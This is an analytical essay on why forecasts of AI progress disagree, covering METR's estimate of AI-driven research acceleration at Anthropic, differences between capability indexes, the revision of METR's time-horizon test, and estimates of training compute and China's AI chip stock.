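L is the serial labour acceleration. The exponent is below 1 because faster staff still share the same computing power for experiments. The final third is progress from larger training runs, which Greenblatt treats as unaffected by L. An L of 1.55 gives a speedup of 1.2, an L of 4 gives about 1.75, and an L of 12 gives 2.9.

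METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier rate and, according to Infobae, attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Applied to the measured 1.9, that share implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The formula then gives an L of just under 4 in October, about a third of the 12 that staff reported. But Greenblatt also finds an exponent of 0.3 somewhat plausible, and with that exponent an L of 12 also gives a speedup of 1.7. The measured pace of progress therefore suggests that the staff's figure is too high but doesn't rule it out.

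| Estimate | Period | Quantity | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 and 1.22 | Late 2025 | Speed on chosen tasks | METR's experiment, 57 developers |
| 1.4 to 2 | February to April 2026 | Value of work | METR's survey, 349 people |
| 3 | February to April 2026 | Speed of work | The same survey |
| 1.55 | April 2026 | Serial labour acceleration, all staff | Greenblatt's judgement |
| 4 | April 2026 | "Productivity" | Anthropic's poll, 130 people |
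| 12 | October 2026 | "Productivity" | Anthropic's informal polls and interviews |

Only some of these figures concern coding. A forecaster who needs a figure for coding uplift has to adjust the others, probably upwards, because Greenblatt's estimates for engineering are higher than those for all labour.

### How fast capability is growing

The dispute about the present growth rate involves fewer definitions but much more secret evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. Its figure of 1.9 is the growth rate after October 2025 divided by the rate before it, measured on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

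The ratio depends on which systems are included. It was 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, before METR added the newest unreleased systems. The three unreleased systems finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Zvi points out that the public systems alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. The unreleased systems make that explanation hard to defend, but only Anthropic can supply their scores.

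METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the cuts and list what was missing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Its staff also disagreed about how to read the evidence. The 1.9 comes from a defined calculation on benchmark scores, but the broader range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement that outsiders cannot reconstruct.

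Anthropic's public risk report in August had already described a considerable speedup of its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

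Anthropic and METR had the same evidence and hardly differed about the size of the effect. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of progress as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July systems may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. For a forecast, the difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is negligible compared with a range of 1.3 to 3.

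A more consequential disagreement is about what caused the speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of notes, the blogger nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's pace of progress about doubled in late 2025, since the change is visible in Epoch AI's public index even without AECI or internal systems. But OpenAI's scores made a similar jump in 2024, when it introduced reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that jump. Anthropic's scores showed no such jump in 2024, so its acceleration may be the same one arriving late. Each company sped up only once, as did the best systems across the industry.

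Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. Epoch fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well they predicted data held back from the fitting. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning systems. But the analysis dates from April, before Anthropic had trained the systems that raised METR's estimate.

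METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of the acceleration by October 2026. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computation used to train a system, was not the cause. In an analysis that Naam cites in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much AI contributed.

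The two explanations imply different forecasts from the same present growth rate. Growth may continue at the new rate if Anthropic has caught up with a method that OpenAI adopted earlier, but the rate should keep rising if AI is speeding up its own development. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio of 1.9 without changing the present rate. A forecast should therefore start from the present rate in points per year, not from the ratio applied to some other trend.

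### Why AECI and ECI give different pictures

In spring 2026, how exceptional Mythos Preview looked depended on the index used. Todd reported that on Anthropic's index, AECI, the system represented about six months of progress in two months. On Epoch's index, ECI, outside estimates put its score at about 161, in line with the existing trend.

Todd's first explanation was that the two indexes contain different tests. Anthropic has not published the details of its index, AECI, but it probably has more coding and more agentic tasks, in which a system carries out many steps by itself. Epoch's index depends more on mathematics at the top of its range. A system that improved mainly at coding would then gain more points on AECI than on Epoch's index. Todd would watch AECI more closely for signs that AI is speeding up AI research, since that research consists largely of coding.

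A reader of Todd's article pointed out a simpler cause. Epoch had not yet scored Mythos Preview, so the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's AECI figures to Epoch's scale. Both verdicts came from the same test results, so a difference between tests could not explain the disagreement. The verdicts differed because the AECI chart compared Mythos Preview with earlier Anthropic systems, while the converted chart also included systems from OpenAI and Google.

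Anthropic's trend had been rising by 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. A company that had been five months behind its competitors could make the same jump by catching up to the industry's trend, and Todd notes that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above the company's old trend, but it was less capable than Mythos Preview and so did not represent the company's best.

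Todd was told that Anthropic had set its scale by giving 130 points to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. The outside estimate had not fully corrected for this, so the true ECI score was probably a little below 161 and even closer to the trend.

These results do not show which index is better. A forecast of Anthropic's next system should start from the company's own scores, and one of the best system from any company should start from the industry's. Combining Anthropic's recent growth rate with the industry's level means assuming that the leader's scores will keep rising as fast as those of a company that was still catching up.

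### Test tasks and real work

Naam argued in November that the charts most forecasters use badly overstate what AI can do at work. The argument drew on success rates that OpenAI and Google had published for their AI systems on tasks given by their own staff. Naam calculates that OpenAI's systems succeed 80% of the time on such tasks when they are about 16 minutes long, and Google's when they are about 9 minutes long. Time horizons estimated from the systems' index scores are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and 6 hours for Google (41 times as long).

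Naam's figure of 16 minutes is already more generous than OpenAI's because it allows that some failures may have resulted from ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks or broken tools.

The choice of success rate also greatly affects how capable a model appears. If success falls with task length as gradually as it did for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks (β = 0.6), a model with an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes.

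Google's figures cover a single period, but OpenAI's show change over time. In September OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July, and in November it released a longer series based on a revised method. Naam finds from these data that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted.

To convert success rates into growth of a time horizon, evaluators have to assume a slope, β, for the curve relating success to task length, and the result is sensitive to that assumption. Suppose that success on three-hour tasks rose from 25% to 50% in six months. The 50% time horizon would have doubled about every 2.3 months if β were 0.6, or about every 3.8 months if the curve were steeper, with a β of 1.

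Staff also choose which tasks to give AI systems, so success rates at work do not reliably measure growth in capability. As the systems improve, people are likely to give them harder and vaguer tasks of the same length, so capability could rise while the success rate stays flat. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but includes only work that is suited to testing.

Much of the gap in level comes from differences in how familiar people are with the tasks. METR times people who know little about the particular task beforehand, while OpenAI's and Google's figures concern work that their own staff know well. Naam notes that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster than the people METR times. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, and a tenfold difference in human speed would account for 3.3 of them.

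The rest could come from how the tasks are set and scored. As Lee wrote in Understanding AI, METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of what people do at work. Automatic scoring also passes work that people would reject. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software fixes scored by automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed. If that held at every task length, no task would be short enough for an AI system to reach 80% success by the maintainers' standard. Forecasters therefore probably can't correct for the gap between tests and work by dividing by one fixed factor.

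Naam's evidence shows that a forecast of AI's usefulness inside a company should not start from an unadjusted benchmark time horizon. It does not show that METR's figures are wrong for METR's tasks. The error arises when the starting value and the threshold come from different kinds of task, as when a forecaster starts from a benchmark result and asks when AI will do a month of an OpenAI researcher's work. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a starting value 33 times too high would make the forecast date about 22 months too early.

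### The gap between Chinese and American systems

On Epoch's index, the best Chinese systems were about four months behind the best American ones in mid-2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a similar estimate in April, when it said its new V4 was three to six months behind the leading systems, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

A lag in months is a difference in scores converted into time. The index rises by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lag corresponds to 5 points. An error of 3 points in either system's score would change the lag by more than two months, so a four-month lag is hard to distinguish from a six-month one.

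A four-month lag also seems doubtful because it implies that a Chinese system as capable as Mythos Preview should have appeared by late summer, and in mid-2026 none seemed close. The index may understate the lag if Chinese systems are closer to American ones in mathematics than in long coding tasks or hacking, where Mythos Preview was especially strong.

How far Chinese systems lag behind American ones also depends on which American systems count. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April without releasing it to the public, and by October it had three stronger unreleased systems. The lag is longer if these unreleased systems are included. Chinese companies may also have unreleased systems, which would shorten it. The gap between released systems is the one needed to forecast when a capability will become widely available, but it can overstate or understate the gap in national capability.

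### What causes the disagreements

Five causes recur in these disputes. For each, at least one comparison gives an idea of its size, although the causes sometimes overlap.

| Cause | Comparison | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Speed or value of work, same respondents | 3 against 1.4 to 2 |
| AI systems included | With or without the newest unreleased systems | 1.9 against 1.7 |
| Test conditions | Index-based estimate or real tasks at OpenAI, at 80% success | About 9 hours against 16 minutes |
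| Respondents | Returning developers or newcomers in METR's experiment | 1.22 against 1.04 |
| Date, with newer systems | Anthropic's staff in October or April | 12 against 4 |

Forecasters need to handle these causes of disagreement differently. When two figures measure different quantities, their average measures neither, so the forecaster has to choose the one that matches the threshold. If the growth rate is known, the forecaster can update an old figure. Bias among respondents affects estimates of growth less than estimates of the level. If the same people exaggerate by the same factor every time, their answers still show how fast the quantity is rising. Forecasters can't assume the bias stayed constant in Anthropic's polls, because the number of respondents rose from fewer than 20 in February to 130 in April.

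Some disagreement would remain after all these adjustments. Even with an agreed definition, Greenblatt would still doubt that Anthropic's staff were four times as productive in April. METR and nostalgebraist would still differ about why Anthropic sped up. These remaining differences belong in a forecast's uncertainty about its starting values.

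## What happens when the test itself is revised or replaced

An evaluator's new figures can also conflict with its old ones if it has changed the test. Such changes are hard to avoid, because AI systems soon score close to full marks on most benchmarks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the harder replacement test has its own scale, so its scores can't simply extend the old trend line.

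METR had to combine three tests from the start, with 170 tasks in all, because no single test had tasks both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It put all the tasks on one scale based on how long humans take to complete them.

*Linking* puts scores from two tests, or two versions of one test, on a common scale. Evaluators estimate the link from the AI systems that have taken both tests, and often only a few have. A trend that spans both tests is therefore uncertain in its link as well as in its level and growth rate.

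### The linking equation

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a simple link as

g(new) = a + b × g(old).

Here "old" and "new" are one system's scores on the two tests, and g is the scale on which the analyst compares them. For time horizons, g is the base-2 logarithm.

If b is 1, every system's log score moves by the same amount, a, so the trend line shifts up or down but keeps its slope. For example, if a is also 1, every time horizon doubles and every forecast date moves earlier by one doubling time.

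If b is not 1, the slope changes too. Each doubling on the old test becomes b doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of D becomes D/b. With b above 1, growth looks faster even though the AI systems haven't changed.

The threshold may then need converting too. If the link were exact, a forecaster who converted both the trend and the threshold would get the same date as before. The date changes if the forecaster converts only the trend and keeps the threshold at the same number of hours. Keeping the threshold is reasonable if the new test measures hours of work more accurately, but not if the forecaster chose the threshold by looking at scores on the old test.

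### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced the first version of its test, Time Horizon 1.0, with version 1.1. METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others. It also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. METR retested 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before and published both values for seven of them.

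| AI system | Time horizon, version 1.0 | Time horizon, version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
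| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Estimates for the older systems fell and those for the newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR calculated it using the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not retested.

METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs. When it ran five systems on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect, some did better with Vivaria and others with Inspect. METR tested GPT-4 0314 on the new tasks while still using Vivaria, so the change of software can't have caused the fall for that model. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new set better overall.

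The new doubling time is just inside the 95% interval for the old one, which ran from 129 to 211 days. This offers only limited reassurance, because the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two versions share most of their tasks.

Starting from Opus 4.5, the waiting-time formula puts month-long tasks 28 months away on version 1.0 of the test and 21 months away on version 1.1. Version 1.1's higher starting level accounts for less than one month of the seven-month difference, and its faster growth accounts for the rest.

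A straight line through the seven pairs of values has a slope b of about 1.26. If this relationship held for much longer tasks, a time horizon of one working month on the old version would correspond to nearly four months on the new one. Converting the threshold this way gives a wait of about 30 months, close to the original 28.

### How well seven systems determine the link

Costa, who audited the public evidence available up to 12 August 2026, also linked the two versions of the test using seven systems and got a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by that slope gives 137 days, with an interval from 119 to 162. The interval for the slope only just excludes 1, the value that would leave the growth rate unchanged.

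Costa's slope may be lower than 1.26 because in March METR removed the regularization penalty that had made growth look too fast, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains.

To check whether one unusual system was responsible, Costa left out each system in turn, and the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275. This check can miss a problem shared by two systems, such as the two versions of GPT-4, which are far below the other five systems in METR's January figures. Leaving out one still lets the other pull down the lower end of the line. With both left out, the slope is about 1.03, with a wide interval from roughly 0.6 to 1.5. Among the newer systems, the revision therefore looks more like a uniform rise of about 23%, which would bring forecast dates forward by less than two months.

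The GPT-4 results also fall in the flat stretch that Fithian found, where a small change in success rates can greatly change a time horizon. Forecasters therefore have good reason to fit the recent trend with and without the oldest systems before they accept the faster growth rate.

Costa used ordinary least squares, which treats the old scores as exact, even though they were uncertain. The version 1.0 interval for GPT-5, for example, ran from 68 to 281 minutes. Random error in the old scores usually makes a fitted line too flat, but correcting for this is complicated because the two versions share many tasks and therefore some of their errors. Costa recommends a method that allows for error in both sets of scores.

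The sample is also too small to detect modest changes in slope. With seven systems, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a difference of 10% would take 31 shared systems if their scores were as noisy and spread out as those of the seven. Choosing systems from across the range of old scores could reduce that number.

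Retesting that many systems is difficult. METR says some of the old systems it tested are no longer publicly available, and others would need substantial changes to the software that lets them use tools. Costa suggests retesting a fixed panel of open-weight systems, which anyone can download and keep. METR has already measured some of these, including DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen systems.

METR's November tests also need a link to version 1.1. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on version 1.1, so the link has to be estimated from weaker systems and then extrapolated to the strongest ones, which forecasts now start from.

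### When the answer depends on the scale

Costa's other comparison links MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Six systems had scores on both tests. The slope depends heavily on how the analyst expresses those scores.

| Scale for the scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit | 1.043 |

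The logit of a score p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost as much as a rise from 80% to 90%. The probit, which is based on the bell curve, has a similar effect. Both offset the crowding of strong systems near the top of MMLU. On either scale, MMLU-Pro looks like a shifted copy of MMLU, but in percentage points, progress looks about a third faster on MMLU-Pro.

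Costa doesn't treat the logit result as proof that the tests are equivalent, because the result's interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159 and detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 systems. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning, so the two tests may not measure the same ability.

Comparing a trend across several tests would help if the tests were independent, but Costa found few independent sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. Costa warns that these are not 52 replications, because they share tasks and methods. The audit includes 50% and 80% time horizons for 26 systems, which would account for all 52. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so neither percentage describes AI evaluation as a whole.

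### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks

Epoch AI's index doesn't depend on a separate link between each pair of tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying method, which estimates the ability of every system and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D))).

C is the system's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A program adjusts these values to bring the predictions as close as possible to the real scores. The original analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, and every system had results on at least four.

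Suppose a system with an ability of 2.0 scores 50% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is then also 2.0. If α is 4, another system that scores 73% on it has an ability of 2.25, even if the two systems have no other test in common. The real calculation has to find all the values at once because none is known beforehand.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or units. The predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every ability C and difficulty D, or if you multiply every C and D by a positive number and divide every α by it. The published index fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting. In a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch says its rough plan is to keep those values as it adds benchmarks.

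Even when a scale fixes the scores of two reference systems, other scores can change. If new results widened the estimated gap in ability between those two systems by 10%, each point would represent a 10% larger difference in ability. A growth rate of 15 points a year among later systems would become 13.6, even if the estimates of their abilities stayed the same.

The method assumes that one number can describe a system's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't literally true. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude systems did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes four abilities instead of one. That could describe such differences better, but a forecaster would have to decide which ability matters for the threshold.

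Few systems do well on a hard new benchmark at first, so most results lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. It may therefore overrate the newest systems, which are the first to do well on them, until later results lower their ratings.

Ho and colleagues also linked their ability scale to METR's time horizons. They estimated that the best systems gained 0.55 units of ability a year, which implies that time horizons double about every four months. But they used data from version 1.0. If Costa's slope applied to their data, the implied doubling time would fall to 3.4 months with no change in the measured abilities.

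A uniform stretch of the scale matters less for METR's finding that Anthropic's growth rate on AECI rose 1.9-fold, because it would multiply the rates before and after October 2025 by the same b and leave their ratio unchanged. A stretch that affected only the harder tests would change the ratio. Outsiders would find this hard to check, since most AECI benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*.

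### How the revision affected a published forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, brought its dates for the Automated Coder forward in April 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update lists the switch to Time Horizon 1.1 as one of four reasons.

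Another factor was new data from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters also shortened their estimates of the present doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The update doesn't list how many months each reason contributed, and the reasons overlap. The shorter doubling times were based partly on the faster trend in version 1.1, and also on the strong results of new systems and further analysis of the existing data.

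With the switch, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 5.4 months to 4.3, nearly the same change as the forecasters made. The switch could therefore explain most of their revision to the growth rate, but they might have reached a similar figure from the new systems' results alone.

The effect of Kokotajlo's lower requirement is easier to separate from the other changes. Lifland's date moved by about as much, although the update reports no lower requirement for Lifland, so a shift of that size didn't depend on lowering the requirement.

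A rough calculation that assumes a constant doubling time can compare the effects of changing the requirement and the growth rate. It starts from Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes and estimates when AI systems will reach three working years. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one working year instead brings it forward by 9. Making both changes brings it forward by 25 months rather than 27, because the doublings removed by the lower requirement would have taken only 4 months each. How much of the 25 months is attributed to each change therefore depends on which one the forecaster makes first.

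These results suggest that the growth rate, which the switch helped to change, mattered more than the requirement. They are not the Project's own results, since its forecasting model allows growth to accelerate.

The switch was also easy to mistake for a recent acceleration. The essay *METR Time Horizons* called the faster estimate of progress the most relevant news in METR's revision and said the current pace suggested short timelines. The lower scores for GPT-4 are evidence about how fast AI improved after 2023, but they don't show whether progress sped up in early 2026. The strong result for Opus 4.6 did provide new evidence about current progress.

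In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that a solid trend in coding uplift would be significantly better evidence than METR's trend. By August, the Project's forecasters gave coding uplift the most weight, ahead of time horizons and company revenue. The April dates are outdated. Zvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that after METR's report on Anthropic, the Project's forecasters all expected an AI system that could take over AI research to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

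## How well present computing power is known

Forecasts that start from computing power avoid the problem of changing tests, because an arithmetic operation is the same unit every year. But AI companies rarely publish how many operations they use, so outsiders have to estimate the number from other evidence. Their estimates of chip sales are usually accurate to within a factor of about 1.5, but their estimates of the operations used in a single training run can be off by a factor of 30.

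### Two ways to estimate training compute

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. For systems whose developers give no total, Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out two main methods. One counts the operations that the training requires:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data.

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the system, and the tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the system performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce its output. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Training a system with 70 billion parameters on one pass through 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a system uses only some of its parameters for each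 token, only those are counted in this calculation.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time.

Peak speed is the number of operations per second in the chip's specifications. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve, typically 30 to 50% in large training runs, because they spend time waiting for data. Epoch AI uses the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 system whose developers reported that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. With a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, training would have taken 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. At 50%, the total would be 13.5 × 10²¹. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires an assumption about utilisation.

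Epoch also estimates some systems' training compute from their benchmark scores, using curves that relate scores to compute, fitted to systems whose training compute is known. A forecaster studying how capability depends on compute has to leave these estimates out, because they were calculated by assuming a relationship between the two.

Each figure in Epoch's database has a confidence grade, which stands for a 90% interval. The interval extends by a factor of 3 in either direction for a "Confident" figure, 10 for a "Likely" one and 31 for a "Speculative" one. The figure for GPT-4 is graded "Speculative" because it depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time, so the top of its interval is nearly 1,000 times the bottom.

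### An estimate with four uncertain factors

Suppose a company trains a new system on Nvidia's H100 chips and publishes nothing about the run. An outsider might estimate these ranges, with the geometric mean of each range's endpoints as its middle value.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Peak speed per chip (operations per second) | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
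| Utilisation | 30% | 39% | 50% |
| Training time | 60 days | 85 days | 120 days |
| Training compute (operations) | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 21 × 10²⁶ |

Peak speed is given as a range because an outsider may not know which number format the company used. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the more precise 16-bit numbers. The middle result is close to the largest known training run, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

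The high result is 27 times the low one, but the four factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the squares of the ranges' widths add on a logarithmic scale. The combined 90% interval then extends a factor of 2.4 above and below the central estimate, from 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 9.7 × 10²⁶. The number of chips contributes about 60% of the variance, so a reliable chip count would reduce the uncertainty more than a better figure for utilisation would.

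The interval is still far narrower than Epoch's for speculative figures, partly because the ranges in the table are guesses. The errors may also not be independent, since the chip count and the training time could both come from one mistaken press report.

### Missing figures are not a random sample

Costa found no training-compute figure, not even a speculative one, for 19 of the 27 closed systems in the audit, including every closed release from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had a figure.

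Dropping the systems without figures and fitting a trend to the rest would be harmless if the gaps were random, but Costa argues that they depend on the developer, the date and whether the system is open. Suppose that closed systems use five times as much training compute as open-weight systems of the same date, that both grow fivefold a year, and that a sample has equal numbers of each in 2025 but only open-weight systems in 2026. The sample's geometric mean would grow only 2.2-fold over the year and end at a fifth of what the closed systems used. A forecast based on this sample would start too low and grow too slowly. Giving each missing system a wide range is better than leaving it out, which assumes that it resembles the systems that remain.

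The gaps also affect the best-known growth figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) says the training compute of leading language systems has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Costa took most compute figures from Epoch's data, so the fivefold rate probably describes the years before 2026 better than the present.

### Counting the world's AI chips

Chip sales are better documented than training runs because the largest seller, Nvidia, publishes its revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes using Nvidia's comments to investors to split that revenue among chip types, then dividing each part by an estimated price to estimate the number of chips sold.

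Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 Hopper chips, Epoch's estimate of the chips' combined computing power was only about 7% too low.

Other companies reveal less. Google designs its own chips, for example, so Epoch AI estimates their number from production costs and the revenue of Google's supplier, Broadcom. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The estimates for Amazon are the least certain.

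To add up different chips, Epoch converts them to *H100-equivalents*. It divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. By this measure, the main designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. This total includes chips that buyers haven't installed yet and some that they have retired, and it doesn't account for differences in memory and software that affect how fast the chips run in practice.

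### Why China's share is uncertain

Chinese companies buy some foreign chips legally, smuggle others, use chips made in China and rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each amount separately, for a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
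|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The figure for smuggling is especially uncertain. News of one alleged plan to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The total also depends on whether chips rented abroad count as Chinese computing power. Without them, it falls to 1.8 million.

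A day later ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, based on demand. Corvino calculated that China's AI services and training need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, assumed that 20% of all chips are working at any moment, and also got a total of 2.8 million. The two authors had not shared their numbers, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Corvino thinks the share of chips at work could be anywhere from 10 to 30%, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. The Chinese company Tencent's estimate that average use is under 30%, reported in ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026), fits Corvino's range but doesn't narrow it.

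Even the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is in dispute. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 chips for 2025 and industry sources who expected 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates 805,000, but McGuire says the same firm estimated 200,000 to 300,000, limited by a memory shortage. Epoch AI favours about 800,000. It suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, whereas Huawei also used imported memory and processors made in Taiwan.

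McGuire had deliberately assumed a high figure of 800,000, double the highest public estimates, and still found that Huawei would make only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The dispute therefore has little effect on a comparison with Nvidia, but it greatly affects forecasts of what Chinese companies can train on Chinese chips.

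### What satellites show at Horinger

An analyst can also count the chips at a single site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers.

Epoch's analysts measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, because the heat it can remove indicates how much electricity the chips can use. They treated traces of movement on the cooling fans as a sign that a building was operating. They estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. They assumed that about 76% of the racks were full, the reported average for the surrounding development zone. If every rack were full, the site would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

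Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch estimated the site's eventual cooling capacity at 286 megawatts and compared this with the 304 megawatts of the electrical substation and the 230 megawatts of the backup generators. The figures agree reasonably well, but this confirms the power supply, not the number or type of chips.

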